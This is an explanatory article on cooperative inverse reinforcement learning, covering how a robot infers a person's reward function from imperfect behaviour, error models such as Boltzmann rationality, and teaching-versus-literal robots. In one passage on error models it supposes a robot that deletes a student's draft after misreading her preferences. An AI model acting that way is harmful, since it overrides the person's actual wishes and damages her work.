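# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the problem of discarding human mistakes

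## Inferring what people want from imperfect behaviour

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a robot working on the same task. Both are scored on how well things go for the person, but only the person knows what counts as going well. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people actually want. The robot has to infer what the person wants largely from what the person does. But people do things they didn't mean to do or that they regret, so the robot also needs some assumption about which behaviour to set aside as mistakes.

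A woman plans to exercise before work and pays for a gym, but most mornings she stays on the sofa. A helper who has watched her for a month and wants to be useful can't tell from those mornings alone whether she prefers the sofa or wants to exercise and keeps failing. If she prefers the sofa, the helper might bring her coffee and offer to cancel the membership, but if she wants to exercise, a knock on the door at six would serve her better.

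*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members on a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Members predicted that they would go 9.50 times a month, but they actually went 4.17 times. A helper trying to infer what these people wanted would reach different conclusions depending on which of their real choices it saw. If it saw only the contracts and assumed that people forecast their own behaviour correctly, it would conclude that monthly members go at least twice a week. If it saw only the attendance records, it would put their interest in exercise at about one visit a week. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that members were overconfident about their future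 self-control or efficiency, though they allow that pressure from the clubs' sales staff could account for most of their findings.

### Reward functions, policies and planners

A *reward function*, written R, scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act to get a high score, and does not refer to prizes or pleasure. For the woman above, R might give 10 to a morning at the gym and 4 to a morning on the sofa. A *policy*, written π, specifies what an agent does in every situation, including when the alarm rings and it is raining, when it is dry, and when a friend is waiting outside.

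Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the process that turns a person's reward function into a policy the *planner*. In their model, the planner includes all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias. They write p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function and π is the policy. A perfect planner always picks the actions with the highest total reward, but real people forget things, misjudge how long tasks take and give in to temptation. An observer sees behaviour, which is at best a sample of π, and has to infer R from it without observing p.

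That backward reasoning is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) treated the task of IRL as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Someone who behaves optimally always does what she most wants to do, so under that assumption a morning on the sofa proves that she wanted to be there.

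*Regret* is the reward lost by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one. Suppose the woman's true scores are 10 for the gym and 4 for the sofa, and the helper infers the reverse and arranges a quiet morning at home. The regret is 10 − 4 = 6. Had the helper inferred 8 and 5, it would still have sent her to the gym, and the regret would have been zero, because an error about R causes regret only when it changes what the helper does.

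Economists make a similar inference. Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, from the 1930s and 1940s, derives people's preferences from their choices by assuming that they choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann think this assumption is often an acceptable approximation but can be taken too far, since a person who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

### Four ways of going wrong

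Random slips don't favour one direction. Someone who wants the fourth floor might press the button for the fifth one day and the third on another. Over many rides, her slips scatter around the fourth floor, so an observer who counts the presses will find the floor she wants.

A systematic error recurs in the same direction, so it does not average out. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. This is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. An observer who concluded that the student wanted to be late would probably not be corrected by watching the student write ten more papers, because those would tend to be late too.

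People also act on false beliefs, even though their planning may be sound. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a man who sets off for a noodle shop, not knowing that it has closed, and ends up eating at a vegetarian café further down the road. An observer who assumes he knew about the closure will infer that he likes vegetarian food.

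Short-sightedness, or myopia, means giving later consequences less weight than the person's own reward function gives them. Many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. Evans and colleagues reproduce this switch with hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first stretch of delay and more gently after that. The simplest version divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + d. A month ahead, the two sums are worth 100/31 ≈ 3.2 and 110/32 ≈ 3.4, so the person prefers the larger one. When the day arrives, they are worth 100/1 = 100 and 110/2 = 55, so the person prefers the smaller one. The person's liking for money has not changed. The same switch can happen with exercise, where the effort comes at once and the health benefits come later, so someone can plan on Sunday evening to exercise at six on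 Monday and then not do it.

These kinds overlap. A false belief that nobody corrects produces the same error week after week, and so does short-sightedness. Whether the errors cancel out matters most to a helper trying to infer R.

People's failures to exercise as they intend are probably not random errors. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) pooled 92 studies with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising, which means intention accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in behaviour (0.41² ≈ 0.17). *There remains a significant intention-behavior gap in physical activity* (Jackson, 2023) reports an earlier meta-analysis that put the gap between intention and behaviour at 47.6%. That analysis also found that very few people who had no intention of being active were active anyway, and random errors are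 unlikely to run so heavily in one direction. However, both figures rely on what people told researchers they intended, and some may have given the answer that sounded respectable.

### Setting the mistakes aside

One way to help a person is to infer her reward function from her behaviour, treat her departures from it as errors, and help her get what she wants. In an AI Alignment Forum post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a system that observes what a user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and tries to make the world better according to those preferences, perhaps asking questions along the way. He thinks this approach is particularly promising, partly because researchers can build and test such systems now. The robot is meant to help satisfy the preferences it infers without adopting them as its own. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot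 that learns from someone's mornings that the person wants coffee should help the person get it, but should not start wanting coffee itself.

Machine learning predicts behaviour well, so a machine could copy people instead of working out what they want, but it would copy their mistakes too. An assistant that ran the woman's mornings exactly as she runs them would book the exercise class and cancel it at six. Greater accuracy would not help, because, as Christiano points out, a perfect model of human behaviour would only let the machine match people, not do better than them. Evans and colleagues give the example of a man who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict each time he smokes and still be wrong about what he values.

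Copying people's behaviour is enough for some purposes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) separates two uses of IRL. Imitation learning aims to reproduce an expert's performance, and the inferred reward function need not match the expert's real intentions so long as it improves the imitation. Preference elicitation aims to find out what the person wants, so a wrong reward function is a failure even if it predicts behaviour well. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a reward function is useful when the machine must outperform the people it learned from or work in surroundings they never faced. Copying would not help the woman on the sofa, because she needs a helper that does better than she does by her own standards.

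### Why the error model decides the answer

To discard mistakes, the robot needs an *error model*, an assumption about how the person's actions depart from the best ones. The same behaviour yields a different reward function under a different error model. In Shah and colleagues' example, a student loses sleep in pursuit of a deadline and then misses it. If the robot assumes no error, it must conclude that the student prefers this outcome. If it assumes random noise, it can tell that something went wrong but not in which direction. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later still. If the robot accounts for the planning fallacy, it can settle on the first explanation. If it attributes everything to hyperbolic discounting, it may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake. Shah and colleagues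 imagine this robot deleting the draft so that the student can enjoy starting again.

The error model determines which parts of a person's behaviour the robot discards and which it keeps, so Christiano says that it "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". He accepts that a simple error model can be good enough in a narrow domain where people behave more or less rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that one will be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

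More evidence about a person can help a robot infer what she wants, but how the robot interprets that evidence depends on its error model. Some people pay a personal trainer to force them out of bed at six for a workout. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) treats such payments as evidence that people are not fully rational, since a rational agent could carry out yesterday's plan and would never pay to lose the option of staying in bed. If the woman on the sofa hired a trainer, a robot whose error model included failures of self-control would take this as a strong sign that she wants to exercise. A robot that allowed only for random slips would have to treat the payment as another slip, or infer that she values having a trainer for its own sake.

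Her words raise the same difficulty, because she says she wants to exercise but behaves as if she does not. *Learning meta preferences*, another Alignment Forum post, argues that a robot in the CIRL game could legitimately take either the stated or the revealed preference as the true one, because nothing in the design favours either and the choice depends on the robot's model of human rationality. The post lists procrastination, addiction and unwanted prejudice among the human habits that do not fit a model of true preferences plus noise.

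Most of the error models in use are much simpler than this. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation as the three most common. Boltzmann rationality assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones and otherwise err at random. Causal entropy maximisation also assumes that people depart from the best policy only through randomness. The real relation between what people want and what they do is more complicated than any of these models, so some *misspecification*, a difference between the robot's error model and how the person behaves, is almost certain. How much harm it does, and for which kinds of mistake, is still an open question.

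Researchers have several kinds of evidence on that question. A worked example with a few choices and made-up numbers can show that a robot with a particular error model would learn the wrong thing, but not how often such circumstances arise. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, though it may concern a worst case that people seldom produce. In a simulation, the experimenter writes the reward function and so can measure regret exactly, but must also invent the mistakes, as Shah and colleagues did when they built artificial agents that were overconfident, underconfident or short-sighted. Studies of people involve real mistakes, but researchers can't be certain what the people wanted. Products that learn from their users' behaviour show what happens outside the laboratory, but what the users want is just as uncertain, and the company's own aims also influence the results. Economics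 and philosophy offer arguments about whether the woman on the sofa is making a mistake at all, a prior question that no amount of data about her mornings would settle.

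## The cooperative game between a person and a robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed CIRL to fix two flaws in plain IRL. The first is that a robot might learn to try to get the person's coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by giving the robot a single permanent objective, to maximise the person's reward. The second, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if no robot were there. Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A person who wanted the robot to take over would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what a button does or make a bad cup under supervision. Plain IRL doesn't allow any of this, because the robot only observes and the person ignores it.

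### The rules of the game

A CIRL game has six components, written ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. S is the set of states the world can be in. A_H and A_R are the sets of actions available to the person and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. Θ is the set of reward parameters the person might have, and R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward for a pair of actions in state s if her parameters are θ. P₀ is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. Because γ is the same at every step, it never causes the switch from preferring $110 later to preferring $100 now that occurs with hyperbolic discounting.

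For the woman on the sofa, θ might represent how much she values a morning at the gym compared with a morning at home. The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only she learns θ. At each step, they both see the state of the world and choose an action, then each sees what the other did. The world then moves to its next state, while θ stays the same. Both receive the reward R at every step, but the robot can't work out θ from its reward because its policy may use only past states and actions.

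A reviewer for NeurIPS (2016), the machine learning conference that published the paper, found it strange for the person to know a probability distribution over her own preferences, and suggested reading P₀ as the robot's initial belief. She would still need to know P₀, because she has to anticipate how the robot will interpret her actions. The game also requires her to know θ, though not to be able to put it into words, so the definition excludes a woman who is unsure whether she wants to exercise.

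Because the person and the robot share a reward, both gain when the person teaches and the robot learns, so the designer doesn't have to add teaching or learning as a goal. Economists study a similar relationship between employers and employees. Unlike an employee, the CIRL robot has no wishes of its own, so any conflict between it and the person comes from its ignorance of θ.

### Why the robot only needs its belief

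Games in which several players share a reward but see different things are usually very hard to solve, and the general algorithms take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every CIRL game has an equivalent partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent can't see the whole state and has to act on probabilities.

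The proof imagines a coordinator that sees everything both players see except θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the woman a rule, such as "if you prefer the gym, put your shoes by the door; if you prefer the sofa, leave them in the cupboard". She follows the rule for her own θ. Because the coordinator wrote the rule, it knows which values of θ fit her action and updates its probabilities for θ. Only θ is hidden, so the POMDP has |S| × |Θ| states. For example, it has 40 states if there are 10 states of the world and 4 possible values of θ.

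The robot therefore needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ. If two different months of mornings would both leave it 70% sure that the woman prefers the gym, it can forget which month it saw. One NeurIPS reviewer thought the proof in the submitted version was wrong or unclear, but later work on CIRL has relied on the result.

The coordinator can interpret the woman's actions correctly only because it wrote her rule. The optimal pair of policies is the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before she learns θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that such coordination is infeasible, since nobody can program the person. A real robot has to guess her rule, and if it guesses wrong, its belief about θ will be wrong too.

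### Paperclips and staples

The paper's main example is a game of two moves. A person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes a large batch alone. She can make two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The robot can make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. It learns nothing more about θ after her move, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it should then act as if θ were equal to the mean of its belief.

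Suppose she behaves like an expert who ignores the robot. She makes two of whichever item she prefers, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. When a robot that expects this sees two staples, it infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. At that mean, 90 staples are worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 and 50 of each item are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples.

Now let θ be 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. If she makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, which are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. By making one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own move and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

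The same calculation gives the range of θ in which the sacrifice is worthwhile. If she starts with staples, they make 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). If she starts with one of each, they make 51 of each, worth 51. The second total is larger when θ is above 41/92 ≈ 0.446, and the same comparison with paperclips gives an upper limit of 51/92 ≈ 0.554. In the equilibrium, she makes one of each throughout that range. The robot's best replies are the same as before, so neither has a reason to change.

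The robot's choice depends on how strongly she prefers one item to the other, but expert behaviour reveals only which one she prefers, so it is not the best teaching here. The theorem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw from the example is only that such games exist. In this game the average benefit is small. The range covers 10/92 (about 11%) of the possible values of θ, and the total reward averaged over all possible values rises from 69 to about 69.3.

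One of the conference's reviewers asked whether the result arises only because the person and the robot can make different things. In this example it does, because if both could make the same batches, the robot could copy the person's choice and be right for every θ.

### Demonstrations on a grid

That objection does not apply to the paper's experiment, in which the person and the robot have the same moves. A simulated person steers the robot around a grid, starting from the centre, and the robot then starts from a random square and moves by itself. Each square's reward is a weighted sum of features that measure how close the square is to certain fixed points, and θ is the vector of weights. The robot infers θ by maximum-entropy IRL, which models the person as choosing better paths more often than worse ones.

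Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two kinds of demonstrator, an expert and a teacher. The expert goes to the best square and stays there. The teacher chooses the path τ that maximises φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖², where φ(τ) is the path's feature totals, φ_θ is the average feature totals the robot would expect from someone with reward parameters θ, and η is the weight on teaching. The first term is the reward along the path, and the second penalises paths whose feature totals would mislead the robot about θ. On a map with two good areas, the expert visited only the better one, and the robot learned little beyond the location of the maximum. The teacher visited both, and the robot's inferred map was much closer to the true one.

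The experiment compared the expert and the teacher on 500 random sets of reward parameters, with 3 features and with 10. The teacher did better in both cases, on regret and on two measures of the distance between the inferred and true reward functions. Part of this advantage may come from the robot seeing only one path, as another reviewer suspected, since an expert who started from several places would also reveal more of the map.

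In a follow-up experiment, they varied how close to optimal the robot expected the person to be. At one extreme, the robot treats her path as random and learns nothing from it. At the other, it expects her to take the single best path, but many reward functions have the same best path, so she can't show the robot which one is hers. Regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise. But the simulated person made no mistakes, and left the most rewarding path only to teach the robot. The result therefore shows that a robot can learn more from a careful teacher if it expects some noise, but not whether noise is a good model of real errors.

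### Where mistakes enter

None of the six components that define a CIRL game labels actions as mistakes or discards irrational ones. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, so the new probability of each θ is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability that a person with that θ would have done what she did. The last factor comes from the policy that the robot attributes to her, and errors enter the calculation only through this factor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe many existing IRL algorithms as best responses to different attributed policies, including those of an expert and a "noisily expert" person.

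When the robot sees two staples, its mean for θ is 0.25 if it thinks the person is an expert, and 1/6 if it thinks she makes one staple and one paperclip whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3. In both cases it makes 90 staples. If it thinks she grabbed whatever material was nearest, two staples are equally probable for every θ, so its mean stays at 0.5 and it makes 50 of each. In CIRL, discarding a mistake means that the action doesn't change the robot's belief. If the robot thought she had confused the two machines, it would take the staples as evidence that she likes paperclips and make 90 of those.

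The optimal pair of policies specifies one policy for the person, in which she makes no mistakes. A robot that expected the woman on the sofa to follow this policy would have to interpret her missed mornings as either what she wants or a deliberate signal.

### Teachers who make random errors

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfectly rational person with a model from cognitive science of how people teach. In that model, a teacher picks examples for their effect on the learner, and the learner knows this. The person is *pedagogic* because she considers what the robot will infer from her actions. The robot is *pragmatic* because it takes this into account when it interprets them. Each could then reason endlessly about the other's reasoning. Fisac and colleagues avoided this by looking for a fixed point, where the person's way of choosing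 actions and the robot's way of interpreting them fit each other.

At each step, the person sees the robot's move and then chooses her own. The value of each option is the total reward the team can expect after it, including the benefit of a better-informed robot. Her choices are Boltzmann-rational, which means she is more likely to choose options with higher values but sometimes makes mistakes. Some of this noise represents her uncertainty about what the robot currently believes. The robot updates its belief assuming she chooses this way, and then takes the action with the highest expected value.

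In the cooking game, the person wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. When she does nothing on her second turn, a pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, because she would have added spinach if she wanted salad. A robot using standard IRL does not infer this from the same actions.

They also solved a four-recipe version for several values of β, which rises with the person's rationality. At β = 5, the pragmatic-pedagogic team cooked the right recipe 97% of the time, against 46% for standard IRL. With a perfectly rational person, the figures were 100% and 71%. At β = 1, where the person is very erratic, the figures were 29% and 24%, so teaching made up for moderate noise but not heavy noise.

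There can be more than one fixed point. A person could press a blue button to ask for a blue object and a red button to ask for a red one, but the opposite code would work just as well if the person and the robot both used it. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, and the model does not yet explain how a robot would. The method is also too slow for large games, since solving a POMDP is intractable in general.

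*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation and allowed for more kinds of error. In the original reduction, the coordinator has to consider every rule it might give the person. A rule assigns one of her actions to each possible θ, so there are |A_H|^|Θ| rules, and the coordinator can combine each with any of the robot's |A_R| actions. If the person and the robot have three actions each and there are six recipes, the coordinator has to consider 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 combinations at every step.

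A Bellman update works backwards from the end of a game, computing the value of each situation from the values of those that can follow it. Malik and colleagues noticed that when the computer reaches a given step, it has already planned the robot's reply to each action the person might take. The person knows θ, so the computer can find her best action for each θ and drop all other rules for choosing her action, leaving only the robot's three actions to consider. They prove that the resulting policy is still optimal. With three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four, the old method ran out of memory. Later programs such as AssistanceZero (2025) use approximation to handle larger games.

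The same change lets the person be less than rational. Instead of assuming she takes her best action, the update can use any probabilities over her actions that depend on the actions' values. She might choose noisily, for example, or take the best action nine times in ten and otherwise pick at random. But those values have to be correct. The update therefore covers people who choose carelessly after evaluating their options correctly, but not people who misjudge their options, such as the man on his way to the closed noodle shop or anyone short-sighted.

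Malik and colleagues then tested what happens when the robot is wrong about the person. The table shows the share of simulated four-recipe games in which the team cooked the right recipe.

| How the person acted | Robot expected a rational teacher | Robot expected a noisy teacher | Robot expected a rational expert | Robot expected a noisy expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching, no noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
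| Teaching, with noise | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Not teaching, no noise | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Not teaching, with noise | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The person's behavior affected success much more than the robot's assumptions did. For the noisy person who wasn't teaching, the correct error model raised success from 36–41% to 48%. The same error model did worst with people who were teaching.

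The experimenters also tested a systematic error, in which the person was too fond of waiting, and again found that teams did much better when she taught. But they produced this error by giving her a reward of 0.25 each time she waited, so in the terms of the game she liked waiting. The experimenters chose to count this as a bias and measure success by the recipe alone.

### Whether the robot should expect to be taught

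These results depend heavily on people teaching the robot, so Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study with 12 volunteers, ten of whom had a technical background. Each cooked with two virtual robots, knowing that only one expected teaching. That robot did clearly better when there were five possible recipes and about the same when there were fewer. Ten of the 12 volunteers preferred it. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary. The game also had only two turns, which makes teaching unusually easy.

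A robot that expects people to teach will read signals into ordinary behaviour when they aren't teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) prove that in any game with a shared payoff, a robot that interprets people literally, as though they were not teaching, is more robust to being wrong about whether they are. In experiments with human data, they also found that the teaching assumption was sensitive to error.

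In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) argue the opposite, and their example helps show where the disagreement lies. A person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person adds the third block, and then the robot adds the fourth. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

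Suppose the robot starts with a 20% belief that she wants the wide shape, and she places her block at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape always does this, and someone who wants the tall shape and isn't teaching does it half the time. The literal robot's belief in the wide shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3, so it puts the last block on top and builds the tall one. Whenever its initial belief in the wide shape is below 1/3, nothing she can do will get her the wide shape. It doesn't help if the robot assumes she is more rational, because both moves are already perfectly rational for someone who wants the tall shape. A pragmatic robot expects someone who wants the tall shape to start at the top, which is no worse for her, so it treats a block at the side as a sure sign that she wants the wide shape.

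Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal has a free signal of this kind, one round of such reasoning reaches an optimal pair of policies, and a computer can find that pair quickly. The proof applies in the limit where the players are perfectly rational, and the analysis leaves out clumsy moves, such as placing a block far from the others. They also argue that pragmatic robots give people more control, even if the robots' models of people are inaccurate, because such robots respond more to what people do.

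In the block game, the pragmatic robot does better than the literal one only if people teach. Suppose one person in five wants the wide shape and the rest want the tall one. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time whether or not people teach. The pragmatic robot is right every time if they teach. If they don't, half of those who want the tall shape start at the side and get the wide one, so the robot is right only 60% of the time.

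### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) studies how a person and an assistant might arrive at a code through repeated play. In each of T rounds, the person sees her current preference θ, which may differ from the last round's, and acts. The assistant sees only her action and replies, and both then see a reward between 0 and 1. The paper defines *assistance regret* as the gap between the total reward the two collect and the total that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have collected.

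They give efficient algorithms for both players that approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that best total. The shortfall below 63% grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is about 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 a round. The loss per round shrinks towards zero with more rounds. If the two agree in advance on a code that lets the person signal, through a string of actions, which policy the assistant should adopt, the shortfall grows only as √T, or about 100 over the same 10,000 rounds. The person's algorithm rarely changes policy and the assistant's adapts quickly, so the assistant can keep up.

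The 63% limit comes from a known problem in computer science. Suppose the person has three signals and the assistant can provide twenty services, each suiting some of her possible preferences. They need to choose the three services that together suit the most preferences. Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 63% of the maximum in such problems is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm for assistance games can guarantee a larger fraction either, unless RP = NP, which would overturn a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

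The guarantee requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins, so it doesn't cover people whose wishes change because of the assistant. If preferences can change in response to what the players do, the loss per round never shrinks in some games. With three preferences and two signals, it can stay at or above one-sixth of a point per round.

The theorems also assume that the person follows the algorithm the paper prescribes for her, so they contain no model of human error. The assistant sees the true reward after every round, whereas a helper would get no report of how good the woman's morning on the sofa had really been. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave to future work the setting of the original CIRL game, a long interaction under a single fixed preference.

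## Treating mistakes as random noise

Fisac and colleagues gave their simulated cook random errors, and most researchers who want a robot to allow for human mistakes do the same. Their error model is Boltzmann rationality, also called *noisy rationality*. Under this model, the probability that a person with reward parameters θ takes action a in situation s is

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b; θ))

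Q(s, a; θ) is the action's value to her, meaning its immediate reward plus the discounted reward she can expect later if she acts as well as possible from then on. exp(x) means e to the power x, where e ≈ 2.718. The sum runs over every action b open to her, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β represents how rational the robot assumes she is.

Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses about the woman on the sofa, "wants exercise" and "wants comfort", and starts by treating them as equally likely. Each morning she chooses the gym or the sofa. The one she prefers is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. Let β be 1, and assume no morning affects the next. If she wants exercise, the formula gives a probability of e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73 for the gym and 0.27 for the sofa. If she wants comfort, the probabilities are reversed.

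Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, and 0.73/0.27 is about e. Each gym morning therefore multiplies the odds that she wants exercise by e, and each sofa morning divides them by e. After seven gym mornings and three sofa mornings, the odds are e⁷/e³ = e⁴, or about 55 to 1 for exercise. The robot is 98% sure that she wants to exercise, and it will treat the three sofa mornings as lapses. Those mornings still lower the odds, which would have been about 1,100 to 1 after seven gym mornings alone.

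At β = 0 every action is equally probable whatever she wants, so the robot learns nothing from watching her. As β grows, her choices approach perfect rationality, which is why Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call it the rationality constant. A robot that assumed perfect rationality in this example could not explain a mixed record, because neither hypothesis allows one. Between the extremes, β controls how quickly the robot becomes confident. The same ten mornings give odds of about 7 to 1 at β = 0.5 and about 3,000 to 1 at β = 2. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove that the robot's confidence rises with its assumed β. They also note that researchers often leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. A β of 1 means little without the scale of the rewards, because only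 the product of β and an action's value matters. Scoring the preferred action 2 instead of 1 has the same effect as doubling β.

### Where the formula came from

Two early papers brought the formula into IRL. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a probability for each reward function instead of a single answer, because several reward functions usually explain the same behaviour. They also did not want to assume that the expert was infallible. They therefore needed to know how probable each action would be under each reward function. They chose the exponential formula because it makes higher-value actions more probable and because it is "easy to reason with".

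They tested the method on two kinds of simulated agent. One had stopped learning shortly before it reached the best policy. The other was short-sighted, maximising its reward over slightly fewer steps than the task called for. On random problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, their method's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and acting on them lost less reward. So the noise model could handle a little short-sightedness from the beginning, at least compared with a method that allowed for no error.

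Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived the formula differently in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to predict taxi drivers' routes, and required the predictions to match the real routes on average in features such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Many probability distributions over routes meet that requirement, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the requirement allows and adds no preference that the data do not support. The probability of a whole route is then proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. There is no separate β because scaling the reward weights has the same effect.

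"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" used 12 weeks of GPS records from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, its predicted route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the real one, against 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route. Ramachandran and Amir's version of the formula, which applies it to each action instead of to whole routes, scored 77.3%. Suppose a driver can take one direct road, or another road that later forks into two, and all three routes are equally good. The per-action version gives each road at the first junction a 50% probability, so the direct route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The whole-route version gives each route a third.

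Professional drivers in their own city are a favourable case for the noise model, since they probably know which routes are good and rarely make large mistakes. The test also measured only how well the model predicted routes, not whether the learned weights matched what the drivers cared about.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a widely used successor to this method, causal entropy maximisation, which models the person as maximising reward plus a bonus for choosing at random.

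Economists have used the same formula for decades without assuming any mistakes. In their version, each option has an average value plus a random shock, and the person always picks the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long right tail, the formula gives the exact probability of each choice. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, explain that the person in such a model is rational, and that the randomness allows for differences in what people want. On this reading, a woman who usually goes to the gym but stays on the sofa one morning may have had a cold and preferred to rest. The formula fits a mistake and a change in preference equally well, so calling the rare choice a mistake requires a further assumption.

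### When the usual choice is the mistake

If the woman instead stays on the sofa on seven of ten mornings, the same calculation gives odds of 55 to 1 for "wants comfort", and the robot treats her three mornings at the gym as mistakes. If she does want to exercise, watching her for longer makes the robot more confident in the wrong conclusion. At the same rate, the odds rise to about 3,000 to 1 after 20 mornings and about 160,000 to 1 after 30.

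Suppose instead that the robot expects her to be short-sighted. It assumes that if she wants exercise, she will still choose the sofa 70% of the time, and that if she wants comfort, she will choose it 95% of the time. These percentages are invented, like the values in the first version.

| | Random noise, β = 1 | Short-sightedness |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the sofa if she wants exercise | 27% | 70% |
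| Chance of the sofa if she wants comfort | 73% | 95% |
| Effect of one sofa morning on the odds for exercise | divides by 2.7 | divides by 1.36 |
| Effect of one gym morning on the odds for exercise | multiplies by 2.7 | multiplies by 6 |
| Odds after seven sofa mornings and three gym mornings | 55 to 1 for comfort | 25 to 1 for exercise |

Under the second error model, a gym morning is strong evidence that she wants exercise, because someone who wants comfort would seldom go, while a sofa morning is weak evidence because it is common whichever she wants. Seven sofa mornings and three gym mornings therefore give odds of (0.70/0.95)⁷ × (0.30/0.05)³ ≈ 25 to 1 for exercise. This robot can also conclude that she wants comfort. If she went only once in ten mornings, the odds would be about 2.6 to 1 for comfort, and if she went twice, they would be about 3 to 1 for exercise.

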